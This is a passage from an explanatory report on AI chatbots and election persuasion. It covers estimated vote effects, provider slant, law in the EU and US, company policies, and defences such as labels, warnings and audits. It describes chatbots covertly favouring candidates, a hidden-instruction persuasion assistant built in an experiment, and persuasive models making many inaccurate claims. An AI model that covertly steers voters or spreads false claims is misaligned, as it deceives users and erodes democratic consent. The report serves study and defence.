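Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the most capable AI, and that a campaign with a weaker case but a better model could beat one with a stronger case. In the March 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4, moved support on immigration by 22.4 points, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, by 18.8. If their effects on votes differed in the same proportion, two campaigns using these models for 21,000 conversations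 each would finish about 170 votes apart. That is less than the gap created by the opponent's 6,000 missing conversations in the previous example.

Anyone can pay to use both of those models, and all the models in the first of the two experiments carried out the persuasion task every time. The British experiments showed that small open models can be persuasive too. Access to an audience is harder to get. A campaign with a large list of supporters, a popular channel or enough money to advertise for months has an advantage that a rival can't easily overcome with a better model.

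### Companies that already have the audience

The firms that run popular chatbots can reach voters without paying for their attention. In a Pew Research Center survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In the invented state, the same share would be 384,000 people, about 18 times as many as the campaign reached.

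Suppose half of them use the same chatbot, and its answers quietly favour one candidate. If this shifts votes by 1 percentage point, as the field experiment estimated for covert persuasion, the candidate gains about 1,900 votes. That estimate is uncertain and concerns an unfamiliar policy, not a candidate people already knew. But exposure would be much higher than in the experiment, because anyone who asks the chatbot about the election will get an answer about it. The same slant would also affect voters in every other state. A dishonest provider is therefore a more serious threat than a dishonest campaign, even if each conversation has much less effect.

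People outside these companies can gain some of the same influence. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests involving the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website that one man controls. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The tests show that one person can become a common source for several companies' chatbots within a single election season, but not that the site changed the chatbots' answers, let alone anyone's vote.

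### False claims and lost votes

AI conversations could spread many inaccurate claims even if they didn't change the result. The most persuasive conversations in the British experiments contained nearly seven inaccurate claims each. At that rate, a campaign that held 21,000 conversations to gain perhaps 1,050 votes would make about 140,000 inaccurate claims. Opponents and journalists can answer a false television advert because they can see it, but they would never see most of these conversations.

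Chatbots can also spread falsehoods planted by others. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated some of its claims. People may be more likely to believe such a story from an assistant they consult for facts than from an anonymous account, but nobody has measured how many voters saw those answers.

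A false claim about how to vote could do more damage than a false claim about a candidate. Lin and colleagues found no visible effect when chatbots tried to talk an opponent's supporters out of voting, but someone who has the wrong date or polling place may miss the election without being persuaded of anything. Bode and Groome report tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University in which chatbots and Google's AI summaries were right about 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. If 100,000 people in the invented state asked such questions, about 5,000 to 8,000 would get a wrong answer. Many would find the right one in time, and mistakes that affected both parties' voters equally wouldn't change the lead. But the answers were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so people who asked in Spanish would be misinformed more often.

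### If governments could shape opinion cheaply

Cheap persuasion could have uses beyond winning one election. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what those in power would do over many years if they could shift public opinion. In each period, an elite chooses between two policies and needs majority support for its choice. Its preferred policy depends on circumstances that change at random. The elite can pay to shift public opinion, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%.

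Suppose 70% of the public supports a policy the elite wants today, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next time. Getting its way is worth 10 units, and moving opinion costs 1 unit for 10 points or 4 units for 20 points. If the elite does nothing now, it faces a 50% chance of having to spend 4 units later to bring support down to half, an expected cost of 2. If it spends 1 unit now to reduce support to 60%, it faces a 50% chance of spending 1 more, for an expected total of 1.5. The elite therefore pays to divide the public even though it already has a majority, because a divided public is cheaper to sway later. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", and in the model cheaper persuasion makes it stronger.

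The incentives change when two opposed elites take turns in power, because an evenly divided public is easy for the next one to win over. The elite in office therefore has a reason to build a majority just large enough to be too expensive for its rival to reverse, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". Competition can leave the public less divided, depending on where opinion starts and what persuasion costs.

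Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean only how close the public is to an even split, not how much the two sides dislike each other. The model also leaves out journalists, citizens and anyone else who might push back. In the model, opinion stays where the elite puts it, but the experiments on AI conversations suggest otherwise. If most of an effect disappears within months, dividing the public today would do little to help the elite with a decision several years away. The model is most useful as an account of what rulers would want from a technology far more powerful than the one researchers have tested.

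### What voters and small campaigns could gain

Bailey and Torres point out that the same low costs could help candidates who can't afford television adverts or a large staff. A candidate for a town council could answer detailed questions from hundreds of residents at 5 cents a conversation, provided the residents got in touch first. Voters could also benefit, especially in local races that newspapers barely cover. Most voters who already ask chatbots about politics want plain facts, and far fewer ask whom to support, according to research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University that Bode and Groome describe.

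In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers it good news that AI seems to persuade mainly with facts and evidence, because a public that responds to evidence can be informed as well as misled. He also describes a worse possibility, in which each side looks for convenient facts, makes up any it can't find, and tries to get them all into language models. The Ballot Brief shows how such a contest might begin, whether or not the site is accurate.

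### The case against alarm

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (September 2026) accepts that AI can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is harder, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, including when people try to use it for good, such as to help smokers quit.

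The cost figures support his argument about campaigns, which spend almost all their money on getting people's attention and still reach fewer than one person in a hundred. His argument is weaker for the companies that run chatbots, because they already have their users' attention. It is also less reassuring in a very close race, where even a campaign that performs poorly might win the few hundred votes it needs.

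Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as inside them, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The absence of visible effects is good evidence against very large effects but weak evidence against small ones. In the invented state, 1,050 votes are 0.035% of the 3 million cast, too few to detect in the official results.

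Another article by Simon, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argues that AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future. He is more worried that it could steadily erode trust in institutions. A campaign's chatbot could damage that trust even if it won no votes. Election officials shared some of this concern in survey data described by Bode and Groome. They worried about inaccurate AI-generated election material and its effect on public trust, which they regard as their most valuable asset.

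## What laws, company rules and defences limit the risk?

To find and persuade voters, an AI agent collects data about people, infers their views from what they say and selects whom to pursue. It may also hide that it is an AI, or make false claims. The main legal rules each restrict some of these steps:

| Rule | Collecting data | Inferring views | Selecting people | Hiding the AI | False claims |
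|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | Yes | In extreme cases |
| California and North Dakota rules | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| US ruling on AI voices | No | No | Partly | No | No |

### Does a conversation count as an advertisement?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) sets the strictest limits on targeting. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. It defines political advertising as preparing or delivering a message "by any means" on behalf of a candidate, party or other political actor. Messages from anyone else also count if they are likely and designed to influence a vote. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are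 exempt. The definition sets no minimum audience, so a candidate's chatbot that makes her case to a single voter almost certainly counts.

Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, a campaign's disclosure duties depend on who runs its chatbot. If the campaign pays a texting firm to run it, voters must see a label that identifies the messages as political advertising and names the sponsor, along with a notice of how much the sponsor spent. If the campaign's own staff run it, the labelling rules don't apply, because the regulation exempts text messages and phone calls when no advertising service is involved. The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft, treats a party's posts on its own accounts the same way. A large party with its own engineers could therefore avoid a label that a small campaign would need if it hired a supplier.

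The labelling rules also suit fixed adverts better than conversations. Publishers will have to add each online advert to a public European repository within 72 hours, once the repository opens. A campaign could easily file its opening text, but its AI agent writes new replies for every voter. It is unclear whether each reply counts as a separate advert.

A company that secretly told its chatbot to favour a candidate might also be covered, since the definition includes messages that an organisation produces in-house to influence a vote. But regulators would have to show that the company designed the answers to influence a vote, and couldn't rely only on the answers' effects. An accidental slant, such as ChatGPT finding more material about one West Virginia Senate candidate than the other, would fall outside the definition.

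The regulation has also made voters harder to reach, because it led Google and Meta to stop selling political adverts in the EU in 2025. Chen and colleagues used Meta adverts to attract people to their chatbot, so a European campaign would need another way to start conversations.

### Choosing voters by what they say

Under the regulation, a campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to the data being used in political advertising. This rules out the purchased records that American campaigns combine with their voter files.

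A campaign may not target people by profiling them with sensitive data, including their political opinions, even if they consent. The ban also covers opinions that the campaign infers from other information, such as the pages someone visits, even if the inference is wrong.

Suppose Tom, the invented voter, lives in an EU country and tells a candidate's chatbot that he supports the incumbent because she protects local services. The chatbot uses this to estimate how persuadable he is, then decides whether to keep arguing, stop or pass him to a volunteer. Using his political opinion to evaluate him and decide which messages he receives looks like the profiling that the regulation bans.

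It is less clear whether the agent may simply answer Tom's point about local services. Any useful reply takes account of what he said, but an agent can reply without scoring him. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, was still preparing guidelines on these rules in March 2026. In a discussion paper, it asked companies how they distinguish "permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling" (EDPB, 2026). The targeting rules also cover only online advertising. A chat on a website is clearly online, but an ordinary phone call may not be.

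A campaign might lose few votes by obeying the ban, because an agent has little reason to screen people who are already talking to it. The ban would matter more for choosing whom to contact and whom volunteers should call, if that took place online.

EU data protection law also applies offline. A campaign that records Tom's support for the incumbent holds sensitive data, even if it never uses the record for advertising. In most cases it needs his explicit consent, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the board's earlier guidance. Campaigns that collect opinions from public social media posts must also have a lawful reason for doing so and be open about it.

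None of these rules requires a campaign's arguments to be true. The Commission's draft guidance states that the advertising regulation doesn't cover whether political messages are factually correct.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains three relevant rules, which take effect at different times.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that gave people the wrong polling date might fall under this ban. An openly partisan agent that makes accurate arguments would not, however persuasive. It is less clear whether secretly steering someone's vote causes "significant harm" in the legal sense.

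Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be able to tell when they are interacting with a chatbot, according to the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's timeline of the law. The EU postponed several other parts of the act in 2026 but left this duty in place, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. The rule applies even when a campaign's own staff run the chatbot, so it covers some conversations that need no advertising label. But it only requires that people can tell they are talking to a machine, so they may not find out which side the chatbot is promoting.

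The third rule will class AI systems intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk". The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) explains that such systems will have to undergo a risk assessment before they can enter the EU market. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That is too late for France's presidential election in spring 2027.

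The high-risk category covers systems intended to influence voters, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that influences them unintentionally. The European Union (2024) also excluded systems whose output people don't see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's logistics. An agent that argues with Tom would probably be high-risk, but a separate model that ranks him for a volunteer's call might not be. Limits on selecting him would then depend on the advertising and data protection rules.

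### American rules

American rules focus more on disclosure. NPR reported in July 2026 that campaigns in California and North Dakota have to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. New Jersey was considering requiring disclosure when generative AI is used to give voters election information. As NPR describes them, none of these measures would stop a campaign from recording people's replies and using them to choose whom to pursue. False claims are harder to restrict, because the US Constitution protects much political speech even when it is untrue.

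Campaigns also generally need someone's consent before an AI voice calls their mobile phone, because the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. The ruling came shortly after a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Shamaine Daniels had begun using the AI caller Ashley in Pennsylvania two months before the ruling. The ruling covers only voices, so it doesn't affect chatbots that send texts. In 2025 the US Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of the law, so private lawsuits that rely on the ruling are less certain to succeed.

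### What AI companies allow

A company can refuse to serve a campaign even when the campaign is acting legally. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips on behalf of a group supporting him. The bot disclosed that it was an AI, but OpenAI's rules at the time banned applications for political campaigning.

Anthropic had banned all campaign material, but in August 2025 it announced that it would ban only uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Under those terms, a campaign could probably use Claude to draft a speech but not to choose which voters to persuade. Anthropic showed that it can enforce such rules when it closed accounts linked to the Malaysian voter-profiling system, but the operators had already used Claude to build the system.

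The companies also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they check for in new models. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and other measures. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. These frameworks are meant for severe, large-scale harm, so a campaign that gained a thousand votes would probably not trigger action under them.

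Company rules work mainly because the company can close a customer's account. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without an account, and the British experiments showed that even small open-weight models can persuade people.

### Labels that say "AI"

People often expect disclosure laws to protect the public from persuasion as well as inform it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labels offer that protection in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned people to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

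The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and labelling them as AI-written made almost no difference. Support rose 0.1 points more with the label than without it (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). If the label reduced the messages' effect at all, it probably did so by less than a fifth. People did notice the label, since 95% of those who saw it believed an AI was the author.

The result may not apply to every disclosure, because calling the model an "expert" could have made it more credible, and a short message is different from a conversation. Other research is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But how persuasive people judge an argument to be can differ from how much it changes their opinions.

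A label lets people decide whether they want to talk to a machine, even if it has no effect on persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that many people consider AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach, but they can't act on that view unless someone tells them they're dealing with an AI. A disclosure rule could therefore protect consent without changing how many votes a campaign gains.

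### Warnings about the motive

People seem to resist more when they learn that an AI may be trying to change their mind. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short warning that language models can present information selectively and that people can instruct them "to persuade or manipulate". All participants then talked with a model that argued that they should change their political views.

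In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). If it reduced the effect of the invented campaign's 21,000 conversations by the same share, the campaign would gain about 545 votes instead of 1,050, at about $143 per vote instead of $74.

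The estimate of "about half" is less certain than its interval suggests. People who saw no warning moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and a warning reduced this by an average of 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4), or about a quarter. The size of the change varied greatly between topics, so the estimated reduction depends on how much weight each topic gets.

Regression to the mean, on the other hand, could make the warning look less effective than it was. The models argued against most people's starting opinions, so some of the measured change would have happened without persuasion. A warning can't prevent that change, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the results suggest.

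Some participants in the second experiment saw the general warning and were also told which side the model would take. Their opinions changed by 3.5 points less than those of people who saw no warning. For people who saw only the general warning, the difference was 3.2 points. The study was too small to show whether the extra detail helped. It also didn't test whether people remember a warning days later or notice one among other text on a phone.

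The EU's advertising label is closer to this warning than to an AI label, because it tells people that a message is political and who is paying for it. If knowing the motive behind a message matters more than knowing that an AI wrote it, campaigns that run their own agents are exempt from the more protective disclosure. People can still be persuaded when they know the motive, however. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation changed people's views even though they could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

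### When a warning blocks accurate information

A warning can also make people reject accurate information from an AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful while correcting economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each of the 2,144 participants held at least one belief that most academic economists reject.

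Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points for people who read nothing, so persuasion was 28% lower (16% to 40%). Of those given the message and photograph, 22% abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who read nothing. A milder version without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%.

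People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards. Orchinik and Rand's more neutral warning did not clearly reduce trust, with a change of −0.8 points out of 100 (−2.4 to 0.7). A politician could accuse a chatbot of bias to protect supporters from manipulation, or to stop them believing accurate answers about the politician's own record.

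A better defence would help people reject bad arguments while still accepting good ones. Training might teach this better than a warning does. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people played a language model being trained. The lesson improved their knowledge of AI and made them less susceptible to persuasion by AI, but the gain in knowledge didn't explain the reduced susceptibility. Lower susceptibility alone doesn't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

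### Checking what chatbots say

Outside audits can catch problems that individual users would miss. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same election questions many times, vary the language or the user's stated politics, and compare the answers. Kevin Greene tested chatbots' voting information this way and found it was less accurate in Spanish. The Washington Post's tests showed how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief.

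A hidden instruction is harder to find because it may rarely affect the chatbot's answers. The covert assistant built by Velez and colleagues brought up basic income in only 11% of the conversations where it had an opportunity to. An auditor who started 100 such conversations would expect about 11 mentions, which would stand out if other chatbots rarely mentioned it. But the auditor would first have to suspect that basic income was the topic to look for. Even a clear slant wouldn't show whether the company had intended it.

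Campaigns' own agents are harder to audit because their conversations with voters are private. Researchers could pose as voters, but they would see only their own conversations. The EU regulation gives approved researchers, journalists and election observers a right to request, free of charge, information about how a campaign targeted its online adverts. It is less clear whether they could obtain the conversations, which they would need to check what the agent had told real voters.
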